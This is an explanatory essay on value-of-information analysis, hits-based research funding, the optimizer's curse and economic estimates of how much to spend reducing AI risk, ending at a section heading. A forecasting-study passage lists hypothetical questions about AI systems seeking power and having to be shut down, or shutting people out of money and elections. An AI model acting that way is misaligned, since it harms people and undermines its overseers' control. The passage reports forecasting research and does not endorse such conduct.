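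If the service could find out for certain, it would adopt the treatment only if it was better. The average gain would then be £600 per patient. The extra £400 is the expected value of perfect information (EVPI). In general,

$$\text{EVPI} = E_\theta\left[\max_d NB(d,\theta)\right] - \max_d E_\theta\left[NB(d,\theta)\right]$$

where $d$ is the decision, $\theta$ stands for the unknown facts, $NB$ is the net benefit and $E$ is an average over everything that might be true. In the first term, the service learns the facts and then decides. In the second, it has to decide first.

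Real trials can mislead. Suppose a trial gives the right answer 80 percent of the time, whether the treatment is better or worse.

| | Treatment is better | Treatment is worse |
|---|---|---|
| Trial favours it | 48 percent | 8 percent |
| Trial goes against it | 12 percent | 32 percent |

If the service follows the trial, it adopts the treatment only in the cases in the first row. It gains £480 minus £80, or £400 per patient, which is £200 more than without the trial. This £200 is the expected value of sample information (EVSI). The formula is the same, except that the service sees only the trial's data $X$ before it decides:

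$$\text{EVSI} = E_X\left[\max_d E_{\theta \mid X}\left[NB(d,\theta)\right]\right] - \max_d E_\theta\left[NB(d,\theta)\right]$$

A trial that is right only 60 percent of the time is worth nothing here. If it favored the old treatment, the chance that the new one is better would fall from 60 to 50 percent. The service would then have no reason to prefer the old treatment, so it could ignore the trial and do just as well.

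For 10,000 patients, perfect information is worth £4 million and the 80 percent trial is worth £2 million. A funder can therefore reject any study of this question that costs more than £4 million, without looking at its design. If the trial costs £500,000, subtracting this from its value gives the expected net benefit of sampling (ENBS):

$$\text{ENBS} = N \times \text{EVSI} - \text{cost} = 10{,}000 \times £200 - £500{,}000 = £1.5 \text{ million}$$

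This assumes that all 10,000 patients benefit from the result. If they fall ill at a steady rate over ten years and the trial takes two, only 8,000 of them benefit, and the net benefit falls to £1.1 million. If the service also withholds the treatment until it has the result, the first 2,000 patients lose £200 each on average, and the net benefit falls to £700,000. An analysis of bladder tests before surgery, *Invasive urodynamic testing prior to surgical treatment for stress urinary incontinence*, subtracts the cost of delay just as it subtracts the cost of the study.

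### Adopt now, and ask separately about research

*The irrelevance of inference* (Claxton, 1999) made the founding argument for using these methods in health care. Claxton, an economist at the University of York, objected to the usual practice of waiting until a treatment's advantage is statistically significant. A treatment with a 40 percent chance of being worse would fail any ordinary significance test, but rejecting it for that reason would lose £200 per patient on average. Claxton wanted health services to choose the treatment with the higher expected net benefit, and to decide separately whether more evidence is worth paying for.

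The best choice may even be a treatment that is probably not cost-effective. Claxton, Ginnelly and colleagues (2004) illustrate this in *A pilot study on the use of decision theory* with a treatment that has only a 47 percent chance of being cost-effective but is still worth adopting, because the possible gains are larger than the possible losses. They add that a health service should adopt a treatment on limited evidence only if it decides about further research at the same time. Otherwise it may never find out that adopting the treatment was wrong.

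In 2020 a task force of ISPOR, a professional society for health economics, published two reports that standardised the method. *Value of Information Analysis for Research Decisions*, by Fenwick, Steuten and Knies, introduces it to people who approve treatments or fund research. The companion report, *Value of Information Analytical Methods*, covers the calculations.

Analysts can also calculate the value of learning one fact while the rest stays uncertain, which helps a funder decide what to measure. *Cost-effectiveness and value of information analysis of NephroCheck and NGAL tests*, a study of tests for sudden kidney damage, valued perfect information at £11.62 per patient, or about £66 million for everyone affected over ten years. Better figures on the course of the disease were worth up to £19 million, but those on patients' quality of life were worth nothing because they would not have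 changed the choice of test.

*The cost-effectiveness of penicillin allergy assessment pathway (PAAP)*, a 2025 analysis of whether to check patients whose records list a penicillin allergy, found that quality of life was the most important thing for a second trial to measure. The original trial had recruited too few patients. The best size for a second trial was 840 patients, which would cost £1.85 million and have a net value of £241.7 million. A trial of 1,267 patients, the number still needed to reach the original target, had almost the same net value, £241.5 million. But a trial of that size would be worth £249 per future patient if it recorded only clinical outcomes, compared with £3,097 if it also recorded costs and quality of life.

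### What happened when funders tried it

According to *Value of Information* (Minelli and Baio, 2015), most funders rely mainly on agreement among experts and other interested parties to choose research, rather than on value-of-information analysis.

Claxton and colleagues ran their pilot for the Health Technology Assessment programme, which pays for studies of treatments that the NHS might use. In 2002 and 2003 they analysed screening for a common cause of blindness in older people, long-term antibiotics for children with repeated urinary infections, and chest physiotherapy for asthma and for chronic lung disease.

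Claxton and colleagues received the physiotherapy topic without a named technique, setting or group of patients, so they first had to invent a decision to analyse. For asthma, they compared massage, spinal manipulation and physical therapy with no such treatment. The four trials they could use had measured different things, and only lung function could be linked to quality of life. The researchers made that link with data from a national health survey, and assumed that any benefit stopped when the treatment did. Each analysis took about six weeks of work, which they thought was too much to do for every proposal because Britain had too few trained analysts.

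*A pilot study of value of information analysis to support research recommendations* (Claxton, Eggington and Ginnelly, 2005) describes a second pilot, for NICE. *Integrating value of research into NCI Clinical Trials Cooperative Group research review* (Carlson, Kim and colleagues, 2018) reports that British committees found this kind of analysis "interesting and potentially useful" but did not change any decisions because of it. Some members were unfamiliar with the methods, and some doubted the models.

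Carlson and colleagues ran an American pilot with SWOG, a network that runs government-funded cancer trials. Between 2015 and 2016, they estimated the value of nine proposed trials. For each, they simulated the trial's possible results and compared the resulting health and costs with those expected from existing evidence. SWOG's executive committee scored each proposal from 1 (best) to 5, saw the estimate, and scored it again.

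| Proposed trial | Estimated value | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer of unknown origin | $16.4 billion | 4.00 | 4.00 |
| Bladder cancer | $2.4 billion | 2.75 | 2.50 |
| Breast cancer, 276 patients | $2.4 billion | 2.75 | 2.88 |
| Pancreatic cancer | $0.7 billion | 2.50 | 2.83 |
| Breast cancer, 60 patients | −$0.03 billion | 2.88 | 3.38 |
| Breast cancer, 1,000 patients | −$0.07 billion | 2.50 | 2.56 |
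| Stomach cancer | −$1.1 billion | 2.50 | 3.40 |
| Bowel cancer, 86 patients | −$1.1 billion | 2.22 | 2.50 |
| Bowel cancer, 102 patients | −$2.1 billion | 3.00 | 4.00 |

After the committee saw the estimates, the stomach cancer trial fell from joint second to seventh, and the bladder cancer trial rose from joint fifth to joint first. But the committee did not change any decision to approve or reject a proposal, and the size of the estimate had no clear relation to how much a score moved. The trial with by far the highest estimated value had the worst score beforehand and the joint worst afterwards. The committee may have had good reasons for this, since it also judged feasibility and scientific strength. No comparison group scored the proposals twice without seeing the estimates, so some of the changes may just be second thoughts.

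The negative values are odd, because a decision-maker free to ignore a result can't be made worse off by learning it. The cost of the trials is far too small to explain losses of $1 billion or more. Carlson and colleagues trace most of the negative values to expensive drugs whose health benefits, valued at $150,000 per QALY, were worth less than the drugs cost. The calculation presumably assumes that doctors would prescribe an effective drug whatever its price. If so, the losses come from prescribing overpriced drugs rather than from the information itself.

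Researchers complained that this punished them for prices they did not control, so Carlson and colleagues also gave the committee estimates that left out treatment costs, and these estimates were all positive. At the end of the pilot, 42 percent of the members who responded supported adding the method to their reviews, 41 percent were neutral and 17 percent were opposed.

Neither Carlson and colleagues nor the British pilot of 2004 reports how the estimates compared with what the research later found. A single trial would provide little evidence about the method. In the worked example, the trial has a 56 percent chance of favouring the treatment, in which case the service does what it would have done without the trial, but that wouldn't mean paying for the trial was a mistake. To test the method, someone would need to follow dozens of trials and check whether the number that went against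 the treatment was close to what the analysts had predicted, and whether doctors then changed what they did.

### How far the estimates depend on prior beliefs

Someone has to estimate the 60 percent prior probability in the worked example. SWOG's cancer specialists found it difficult to say how uncertain they were about a new treatment. Carlson and colleagues therefore surveyed whole committees, not just the people proposing a trial, and gave them figures on how often earlier trials had succeeded. The next table uses the same 80 percent trial to show how much the prior probability matters.

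| Prior chance that the treatment is better | Value of perfect information, per patient | Value of the trial, per patient |
|---|---|---|
| 20 percent | £200 | £0 |
| 40 percent | £400 | £200 |
| 50 percent | £500 | £300 |
| 60 percent | £400 | £200 |
| 80 percent | £200 | £0 |

A funder who is 80 percent sure that the treatment works should not pay for the trial, and neither should one who is 80 percent sure that it doesn't, because one trial wouldn't change either funder's mind enough for them to act differently. An undecided funder would pay up to £300 per patient. Honest disagreement about the prior can therefore determine whether the trial is worth funding or worthless, however carefully the rest of the model is built.

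The trial's value also depends on doctors acting on the result. If only half of them stopped using the treatment after an unfavourable trial, the trial would be worth £100 per patient instead of £200. Claxton and colleagues assumed full compliance on purpose, because changing doctors' habits is a separate activity with its own costs. They accepted that a funder eventually has to compare the two, since spending £500,000 on persuading doctors to follow existing evidence may do more good than spending it on new evidence.

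A more basic limit is that the analyst must list the options in advance. Suppose the trial also has a 1 percent chance of revealing an unexpected way to use the treatment that is worth £5,000 per patient. That would add almost £50 per patient to the trial's value, nearly a quarter of the original £200. An analyst could include this possibility if anyone knew its probability and value, but for most discoveries nobody does. When Shull was crossing weak lines of corn in 1908, farmers were not choosing between hybrid and ordinary seed, so there was no decision to model. The method is therefore much better suited to a late trial of a known treatment than to basic research.

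### Ranking questions about AI risk

The Forecasting Research Institute tried a version of the method on a subject with almost no data. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) looked for events that would be most informative about whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100. They interviewed 21 experts and 3 superforecasters (people with an excellent record of short-term predictions), who each named events, usually at two or three dates, that would greatly change their estimate of the risk. The researchers rewrote these as 75 yes-or-no questions with precise conditions for each answer.

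They then measured how informative each question was. If $U$ is extinction and $c$ is the event in the question, a forecaster gives $P(U)$, $P(c)$ and $P(U \mid c)$, which together determine $P(U \mid \text{not } c)$. The value of the question is

$$P(c)\, D\big(P(U \mid c) \,\|\, P(U)\big) + P(\text{not } c)\, D\big(P(U \mid \text{not } c) \,\|\, P(U)\big)$$

where $D$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero if the answer leaves the forecaster's estimate unchanged and grows as the estimate moves further. McCaslin and colleagues divided this by the value of knowing for certain whether extinction will happen. A score of 5 percent means that the answer should remove 5 percent of the forecaster's uncertainty.

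One superforecaster, for example, gave a 0.5 percent chance that by 2030 AI systems would be shutting large numbers of people out of their money, elections, travel or housing. If that happened, the forecaster's estimate of extinction risk would rise from 0.1 percent to 10 percent. The question scored 25 percent even though the event was so unlikely, because half of the extinction risk the forecaster saw was in futures where it happened.

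Eight superforecasters made quick forecasts on all 75 questions, as did colleagues of the researchers, who stood in for the experts. The researchers used these forecasts to choose a shorter list of questions, which the superforecasters and 11 experts worried about AI then answered more carefully. The table gives average scores for some of the questions.

| Event | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
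| AI unintentionally kills over a million people and the world's response does not reduce the risk, by 2050 | 6.3 percent | not asked |
| AI shuts many people out of money, elections, travel or housing, by 2030 | 3.6 percent | 1.3 percent |
| Developers have to shut down an expensive AI system that seeks power, by 2050 | 1.6 percent | 3.0 percent |
| Heavy AI investment, with alignment very difficult and politicians paying little attention, by 2070 | 0.5 percent | 10.2 percent |
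| No AI system that is both highly capable and aligned, by 2070 | 0.4 percent | 14.7 percent |
| An AI passes the Turing test set out in a well-known bet, by 2030 | 0.3 percent | 0.2 percent |

The last question came from forecasting websites, where it was one of the most popular about AI. Seven of the superforecasters also scored other popular questions from those sites. Among questions with answers due by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as those from the websites. McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge that this is a modest achievement, because the websites weren't trying to find informative questions.

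The ranking of individual questions is much weaker evidence. None of the differences between them was statistically significant. Without the superforecaster with the score of 25 percent, the average for that question would fall from 3.6 percent to about 0.5 percent. The first round of screening was also unreliable. The researchers kept one randomly chosen question from the bottom half, about AI systems buying things on their own, and the experts ranked it second among the questions for 2030, so the discarded questions may well include better ones.

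The forecasts were also unstable. Two superforecasters roughly quadrupled their estimates of extinction risk between the main survey in 2023 and a follow-up in 2024. Many participants initially gave contradictory answers, for instance implying that extinction together with some other event was more likely than extinction alone.

Even with perfect forecasts, the measure would not be enough to choose research, because it gives the value of information to someone whose only decision is what probability to state. *A guide to value of information methods for prioritising research* explains that the method covers estimates as well as choices between policies, so this use is legitimate, but a funder or a government has to act on the answer. In the medical example, the 60 percent trial removes about 3 percent of the uncertainty about the treatment, which would rank it third on the superforecasters'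 list, yet it is worth nothing to the health service. To value a question about AI, someone would have to say which decision depends on it, such as whether to restrict a kind of system, and how much the answer would improve that decision.

Research also cannot answer most of these questions now. A study might change the estimated chance that AI will have killed a million people by 2050, but it cannot reveal today whether that will happen. Waiting for the answer has a downside, as it does in a trial. The experts' scores averaged 5.9 percent for questions about 2050 to 2070 but 0.6 percent for questions about 2030, so the answers they most wanted may arrive too late to help anyone prevent the catastrophe.

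Some of the questions will allow a partial test. McCaslin and colleagues suggest asking participants again once the 2030 answers are known, to see whether they change their estimates as much as they predicted. If they do, it will show that they understood their own reasoning, but they could still be wrong about the risk. The forecasting website Metaculus opened ten of the questions to the public in August 2024.

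## How funders choose speculative research: explicit estimates and hits-based giving

Value-of-information analysis needs a decision that the research could change, and funders of early research often cannot name one. Some still try to estimate how much good a grant will do per dollar. Others fund many projects that will probably fail, in the hope that a few large successes will justify the total spending. Karnofsky argued for the second approach in *Hits-based giving* (2016), when he was running Open Philanthropy.

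### Why fund a project that will probably fail?

Karnofsky compares two grants of $1 million. One is certain to prevent 500 early deaths. The other has a 90 percent chance of achieving nothing and a 10 percent chance of preventing 5,000 deaths. Both prevent 500 deaths on average, so he considers them equally good. A funder who insists on likely success would turn the second one down.

He suspects that the best grants usually look like the second one, partly because of what past philanthropists achieved. Katharine McCormick was the only funder of crucial early research on the contraceptive pill, when the subject was too controversial for governments to fund. The Rockefeller Foundation paid for the crop research that many people think set off the Green Revolution, the spread of high-yielding crops through poorer countries. One such success could make up for many failures. Philanthropists are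 also unusually free to take these risks, because they don't have to make a profit or justify themselves to voters.

People remember these examples, like hybrid corn, because they succeeded, so the examples don't show how many grants failed for each success. It is also unclear how much later the pill would have arrived without McCormick.

Karnofsky argues that if successes are rare and huge, a funder who follows several sensible rules would miss them. He does not require strong evidence, because evidence is expensive to produce and an idea that already has it has usually found other funders. He is willing to disagree with most experts and to take sides in a controversy. He doesn't expect his staff to justify every grant fully in writing, since they might then avoid good projects that are hard to explain. He also accepts some conflicts of interest, because many of the people whose advice he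 valued most were his friends, and he thought he would miss some of his best grants if he excluded them.

He instead asks how much good a project would do if it fully succeeded and how much damage it could do if it was misguided. He wants staff who know a field deeply. He also wants few people involved in each decision, because a large group tends to settle on grants that are easy to defend.

### The case for writing the estimate down

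A critic can check an explicit estimate line by line. *Why we can't take expected value estimates literally (even when they're unbiased)* (2011), which Karnofsky wrote for GiveWell, the charity evaluator he co-founded, quotes an example from Will Crouch of Giving What We Can. One estimate put the cost of treating children for intestinal worms at $3.40 per year of healthy life. The charity Deworm the World spent about 74 percent of its money on such programmes. Crouch argued that even if it wasted the rest, the cost would be only $4.60, which was still very good value. Anyone who doubts the 74 percent can put in another number and see whether the conclusion changes. A funder can also use the same units to compare deworming with, say, a research grant.

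Karnofsky objected to relying on such a calculation alone, because a wild guess then counts as much as a careful measurement. Suppose someone can save a drowning child by ruining a $1,000 suit, but guesses that $1,000 of medical research would save two lives. Someone who compared only the estimates would let the child drown and fund the research.

GiveWell's *Maximizing cost-effectiveness via critical inquiry* reports that the organisation later found serious faults in a leading set of such estimates for aid programmes. GiveWell kept using calculations where it could, but combined them with other evidence and a good deal of intuition.

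### Pulling a rough estimate towards the prior

Karnofsky instead proposed combining each estimate with a prior, meaning what one would have believed without the estimate. His example was BeerAdvocate, a website that ranks beers as if each had ten extra reviews at the site's average score, which was 3.66 out of 5. A beer with three five-star reviews therefore scores 3.97, and one with 200 reviews averaging 4.75 scores 4.70. The second beer ranks higher because its score is much less likely to be due to luck.

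For a charity or a research project, the adjustment depends on how wrong the estimate might be. If both the prior and the error follow a bell curve, the best guess is an average of the two figures, each weighted by the inverse of its variance:

$$\text{adjusted value} = \frac{X/s^2 + m/\sigma^2}{1/s^2 + 1/\sigma^2}$$

Here $X$ is the estimate, $s$ is the standard deviation of its error, and $m$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the prior. In Karnofsky's example, projects are worth 0 on average with a standard deviation of 1, and someone estimates that a new project is worth 10.

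| Standard deviation of the error | Adjusted value of the project |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 8.0 |
| 1 | 5.0 |
| 3 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 0.1 |

The last row is typical of speculative projects, where the true value could easily be zero or twice the estimate. If the error is always as large as the estimate, the adjusted value is $X/(X^2+1)$. An estimate of 10 is then adjusted to about 0.1, and an estimate of 100 to about 0.01. Karnofsky used this result against the argument that work on preventing human extinction must be the best use of money however small its chance of success.

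The result depends heavily on assuming a bell curve, under which a project ten standard deviations above average practically never exists. A commenter on *How much do you believe your results*, a post on an effective charity forum, objects that the adjustment matters much less when a few projects are far better than the rest.

A made-up example shows when this objection works. Of 100 projects, 99 are worth nothing and one is worth 100. A funder picks one and estimates that it is worth 100. The table compares the correct adjustment to this estimate with the adjustment based on a bell curve with the same average and spread.

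| Standard deviation of the error | Adjusted value, one project in 100 is a hit | Adjusted value, bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 100 | 21 |
| 50 | 7 | 5 |

With the smaller error, the funder has almost certainly found the hit and can take the estimate literally. The project is probably one of the 99 worthless ones if the error is larger, and the estimate then deserves little weight under either assumption. Karnofsky's two essays are therefore compatible only if funders know enough about a field to tell a hit from a worthless project, which may be why the later essay so strongly emphasizes staff with deep knowledge.

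### The optimizer's curse

Choosing the project with the highest estimate makes the problem worse. Smith and Winkler (2006) showed in *The Optimizer's Curse* that the top-ranked option tends to fall short of its estimate, even if every estimate is unbiased. The top option usually ranks first partly because it is good and partly because its estimate is too high.

Suppose three projects are all worth zero, and each estimate has an error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates will be 0.85 on average, so a funder who trusts it will be disappointed by that amount. With 30 such projects, the average disappointment is about 2.0. The curse is weaker if the projects' true values differ. The next table gives figures for three projects, taken from Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction of their original paper, which had understated the effect.

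| Gap between each project and the next best | Average disappointment | Chance of picking the best project |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 33 percent |
| 1 | 0.54 | 73 percent |
| 2 | 0.21 | 92 percent |
| 3 | 0.07 | 98 percent |

This problem is especially serious for a hits-based funder, because it looks at many projects and the estimates for speculative ones have large errors. Giving up explicit estimates doesn't help, because, as Coverage Critic's *The Optimizer's Curse Wrong-Way Reductions* (2019) points out, a donor who compares groups informally is still choosing the best of several uncertain options.

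Smith and Winkler's remedy is the same Bayesian adjustment that Karnofsky used. It lowers the top option's estimated value, but it can change the ranking only if some estimates are rougher than others. With Karnofsky's prior, an estimate of 10 with an error of 3 falls to 1.0, while an estimate of 4 with an error of 0.5 falls only to 3.2.

Choosing the prior is difficult. BeerAdvocate's average beer score can be calculated, but nobody knows the average value of a research grant. It's also unclear whether to compare a deworming charity with other deworming charities, with health charities or with all charities. Karnofsky thought that funders could rarely make the adjustment properly with a formula, and that most attempts to do so adjusted too little.

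### How unequal are the payoffs?

The case for hits-based giving is strongest if a few projects produce most of the benefit. Some of the studies in earlier sections fit this pattern. The returns from hybrid corn research could have paid for 69 equally expensive failures. In the British cancer study, nearly two thirds of the net benefit came from people smoking less.

Returns look more even in evaluations of farm research, where half of the benefit-cost ratios fall between 2.9 and 13.5. A funder whose projects had similar returns would have little reason to accept a 90 percent failure rate. But economists seldom evaluate projects that produced nothing, so these ratios are poor evidence of how many projects fail.

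Unequal payoffs alone don't require skill in picking winners. A funder that chose projects at random would get the average return, hits included, if it funded enough of them. A funder needs skill to beat that average, which is the purpose of hiring expert staff.

### Can reviewers tell which projects will succeed?

The largest body of evidence comes from the NIH's review panels. Li and Agha (2015) followed more than 130,000 NIH grants awarded between 1980 and 2008. A score one standard deviation worse was associated with 15 percent fewer citations, 7 percent fewer publications, 19 percent fewer high-impact publications and 14 percent fewer patents. The relationship held after Li and Agha controlled for the applicant's publications, earlier grants and university, so reviewers were not just rewarding famous scientists.

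Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016), in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, looked only at the 102,740 grants with scores in the best 20 percent and found that the scores were a poor guide to productivity. According to *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research*, a 2025 review, the scores identified the best 2 percent but gave almost no information about the rest. Given one more productive and one less productive grant, the more productive one would have the better score about 54 percent of the time, barely better than chance. The NIH usually has to set its funding cutoff somewhere between the best 10 and 20 percent, where the scores are least useful.

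However, neither study can show how good the reviewers are. Lindner and Nakamura (2015), in *Examining the Predictive Validity of NIH Peer Review Scores*, explain that researchers can follow only funded applications, so the worst ones never enter the data. The few grants with poor scores are also unusual. An institute may fund one because its staff see something the panel missed, and it may ask the applicant to fix the faults the panel found. If these grants then do well, the scores look worthless even though the panel was right about the original application.

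Reviewers can probably reject weak applications but not reliably rank good ones, which doesn't help much in finding hits. Even if we take the 19 percent difference at face value, it is tiny compared with a hundredfold difference in payoffs. Similarly, Jones and Summers give the example of venture capitalists, whose early scores hardly predicted which startups would succeed. Karnofsky might reply that he relies on individuals with deep knowledge because panels are bad at finding hits, but we can't tell from the NIH data whether such individuals do better.

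### A funder that uses both methods

Open Philanthropy continued to use explicit estimates after 2016. Its global health and wellbeing team measured grants on a scale where giving a dollar to someone who earns $50,000 a year counts as 1. Giving a dollar to someone who lives on $500 a year counts as 100, because it raises that person's income by a percentage 100 times as large. In 2022 the team aimed to make only grants worth at least 1,000 per dollar on this scale.

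Davidson estimated the return to research in these units, starting with a simplified calculation. The world spends about $2 trillion a year on research, and productivity in the leading economies grows by 1 percent a year. Another $20 billion would raise spending by 1 percent for one year, which would add 0.01 percentage points to that year's growth. If 8 billion people then have incomes 0.01 percent higher for 50 years, the total benefit is equivalent to raising 400 million people's incomes by 10 percent for a year. Giving the $20 billion directly to people who live on $500 a year would do the same amount of good, so research scores 100.

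Davidson then corrected the simplifications:

- Research causes only part of productivity growth, so he multiplied by 0.4.
- Some people may never benefit from the latest technology, so he multiplied by 0.7. He described this figure as arbitrary.
- Higher productivity also leads to more machinery, which raises incomes further, so he multiplied by 1.5.

His other corrections, such as counting benefits after year 50 and allowing for ideas becoming harder to find, nearly cancelled each other out. The final score was 45, far below the 1,000 needed for a grant.

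Typical research would have to be 22 times as good to reach that standard. In most of the alternative futures that Davidson considered, the score changed by a factor of 0.4 to 7, so it would still be too low. The exception was a future in which today's research brings forward a technology, such as advanced AI, that greatly speeds up research. This could multiply the score by more than 100, but in that case Open Philanthropy preferred to spend money on making the technology safe. Harmful research could push the score below zero.

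The estimate didn't rule out research grants. Davidson thought the best projects might score well above average, and that campaigning for more visas for skilled scientists could produce more research per dollar than funding it directly. The team could start from the calculation, but someone still had to judge whether a particular grant was 22 times better than average.

### When science also creates dangers

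In *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, a report for the same funder, Clancy (2023) tried to count one of the harms that Davidson left out. Advances in biology may soon allow small groups to engineer deadly viruses. Clancy imagined a one-year pause in science, which would delay this danger by a year but make people slightly poorer and less healthy later.

| Input | Clancy's value |
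|---|---|
| Income lost because of the pause | 0.25 percent in every later year |
| Health lost because of the pause | About 7 months of medical progress |
| Delay before science benefits the average person in the world | 74 years |
| Time until the dangerous period begins | About 15 years |
| Chance each year that the world changes too much for past trends to apply | 2 percent |

He based his estimates of the danger on a forecasting tournament in which superforecasters and biosecurity experts debated each other. The two groups' forecasts implied very different risks, but neither risk was large enough to cancel the benefits of science.

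| Extra risk of death each year | Value of a dollar spent on science, in Open Philanthropy's units |
|---|---|
| None | 69 |
| 0.0021 percent (superforecasters) | 68 |
| 0.0385 percent (experts) | 48 |
| 0.13 percent (break-even) | 0 |

At the break-even point, engineered viruses would kill roughly as many people every year as Covid-19 did in 2021. Clancy's preferred value was about 60, although his summary gives 70. A simpler version of his model gave about 330, mainly because in that version a one-year pause permanently slows population growth.

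The result is sensitive to the 2 percent in the last row of the inputs, which implies a 22 percent chance that the world will still resemble today's after 74 years, when the benefits arrive. If it were 5 percent, that chance would be 2 percent. The benefits would then shrink by at least nine tenths, and the danger by much less because it starts sooner. Most of Clancy's 2 percent was the chance that AI transforms the world, so anyone who expects that to happen quickly has reason to trust his estimate of 60 less.

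The conclusion can also reverse if a virus might end civilisation. The superforecasters' answers implied a 0.00016 percent chance of this each year, and the experts' answers implied 0.023 percent, about 140 times as high. In Clancy's model, a year of science is worth only 0.02 to 0.03 years of the world's present welfare. A pause would therefore be better if the long-run future is worth more than about 95 years of present welfare using the experts' figure, or about 19,000 years using the superforecasters' figure.

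Clancy thought there was a 3 in 4 chance that the superforecasters were closer to the truth. One reason was that people who gave high estimates of extinction risk were worse at predicting what other participants would say. Another was that the third of participants most worried about AI also thought natural disasters such as asteroids and supervolcanoes were 14 times as likely to kill a tenth of humanity as the least worried third did, which looks like general pessimism. Both reasons are indirect, since someone can misjudge other people's opinions and still be right about viruses.

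He also thought a pause might come too late to delay the danger, and that faster science might get the world through it sooner. He gave each of these a 50 percent chance, which left about a 6 percent chance that faster science is not worth the risk of extinction.

A 6 percent chance of a very large loss can outweigh everything else. If the future is worth 10,000 years of present welfare, the expected loss is about 0.14 years, roughly five times the benefit of a year of science. But Clancy's numbers also imply another 6 percent chance that the experts are right about the danger and faster science reduces it. If the gain in that case were as large as the loss in the other, the two would cancel out. So whether science does more good than harm could depend on a guess that nobody can check.

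Clancy did not add these possibilities up, because he distrusts models that go so far beyond historical experience. He recommended that funders treat faster science and lower risk as separate goals. Karnofsky's 2011 argument supports giving little weight to such a rough estimate. But it does not justify ignoring the risk, because the claim that extra science is safe is about as rough.

### How could a hits-based funder learn that it was wrong?

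If a funder thinks that each of its grants has a 10 percent chance of a large success, it can test that estimate fairly quickly. The chance that 50 such grants would all fail is about half a percent, so 50 failures would be strong evidence that the estimate was too high.

Rarer hits are much harder to check. If each grant has a 1 in 1,000 chance of succeeding, there is a 37 percent chance that 1,000 grants produce no hits. A funder whose grants had no chance of success would see the same result. Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) has made more than 6,000 grants since 2014, but many of them pay for proven health programmes, so even its record is too short to show whether speculative grants succeed that often.

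Failures may also take decades to become obvious, and a success might have happened without the grant. The funder learns less than usual from outside criticism, because Karnofsky expects the best grants to look badly informed to most people. He would expect a future hit to have thin evidence, sceptical experts and enthusiastic friends, but bad grants have them too. He suggests some ways to tell confidence from arrogance, such as admitting uncertainty and studying the strongest objections. These are good habits, but a funder with all of them could still choose badly.

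Some partial checks are possible. The forum post *How many hits does hits-based giving get* proposed a study to count the successes. Funders can also record forecasts that can be checked within a few years, such as whether a team will hire the people it needs or finish an experiment. In 2016, GiveWell began recording numerical forecasts of this sort with some of its grants. Such forecasts can show whether staff are overconfident about ordinary events, but a project can meet every early target and never produce anything useful.

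A better test of a funder's judgement would be to fund a few randomly chosen projects that it would otherwise reject, and compare them with the ones it picked. This would avoid the problem that Lindner and Nakamura found in the NIH data. The funder would have to spend some money on projects that look worse, and if hits are very rare, there might be none in either group. But if its choices did no better than the random ones on any measure after ten years, the funder would have little reason to keep paying for expert selection.

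## Economic models of how much society should spend on reducing AI risk

Coefficient Giving and similar funders compare one grant with another. Some economists have instead asked how much a whole country should spend to make AI less likely to kill everyone. They mostly start from the value of a statistical life, the amount governments use to value preventing one death when they decide, for example, whether a safer road is worth building.

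### From asteroids to AI

The American judge Richard Posner made this kind of calculation in *Catastrophe: Risk and Response* (2004), a book about asteroids, bioterrorism, climate change and particle accelerators (reviewed by Parson (2007) in *The Big One*). According to Reason, Posner put the cost of a plague attack that killed 100 million Americans at $1 quadrillion, counting $7 million for each life and $300 trillion for suffering. The federal government was spending $2 billion a year on research to prevent such an attack. At that cost, the research would pay for itself if it lowered the yearly chance of the attack by 1 in 500,000.

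Such results depend on the dollar value assigned to a life, and Posner did not use a consistent one. A hostile article in Mises Daily reports that he put the cost of human extinction at $600 trillion. That is less than the cost he gave for the plague he considered, and under $100,000 for each person then alive.

Matheny (2007), in *Reducing the Risk of Human Extinction*, estimated that defending the Earth against large asteroids would cost about $2.50 per year of life saved, according to the Lifeboat Foundation. Most of those years belong to people not yet born, but his case did not depend on them. RealClearScience's *How Much Should We Spend to Avert Our Own Extinction?* (2020) quotes him as saying that ordinary life values would justify spending $16 billion to $32 billion a year even if humanity were going to die out within a generation.

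Astronomers can estimate how often large asteroids hit the Earth, and engineers have some idea how to deflect one. Nobody has a comparable record of AI disasters or a proven defence against them.

### The $10 million argument

Charles Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, applied the same reasoning to AI. (He co-wrote *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* and is not the Jones of Jones and Summers.) American agencies value a life at about $10 million. At that value, a person should be willing to pay up to $100,000 to avoid a 1 percent chance of dying. That is more than a year's GDP per person, which is about $86,000. If the danger is spread over 20 years, the amount comes to $5,000 a year, or between 5 and 6 percent of GDP. This figure includes only what people would pay to protect their own lives.

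Jones compares this with Covid-19. Americans gave up nearly 4 percent of GDP, largely by staying at home, in response to a disease that killed about 0.3 percent of people. He does not claim that 4 percent was the right amount.

The $100,000 is the most that a person should pay to remove the whole risk. The right amount to spend also depends on how much risk the money removes, so Jones built a model. In it, people divide their income between consumption and safety for a number of years, ten in the main version. They then face a single moment of danger, and if they survive it they enjoy the rest of their lives. Spending is at the right level when another dollar of safety adds as much to expected welfare as another dollar of consumption. Jones writes this condition as

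$$\frac{s}{1-s} = \eta \times \delta \times V$$

where $s$ is the share of income that people spend on safety. The table explains the other terms.

| Term | Jones's rough value | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Effectiveness, $\eta$: the percentage fall in risk when spending rises by 1 percent | 0.01 | None |
| Size of the risk, $\delta$ | 1 percent | Surveys of AI researchers |
| Value of remaining life, $V$, in years of consumption | 180 | What people pay to avoid small risks |

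Multiplying the three gives 1.8 percent of GDP.

The value of life has the most data behind it. For the size of the risk, Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers, whose median estimate of the chance of a catastrophe on the scale of extinction was 5 or 10 percent, depending on how the question was worded. He deliberately used a lower figure. The economist Lashkari, in *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"*, quotes critics who thought many of the survey's questions were slanted towards existential risk.

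The effectiveness figure is an assumption. Jones finds it plausible that 1 percent more spending would lower a 1 percent risk to 0.9999 percent, but gives no evidence. Lashkari's slides mark this step with two question marks.

### Why the model gives 15.8 percent

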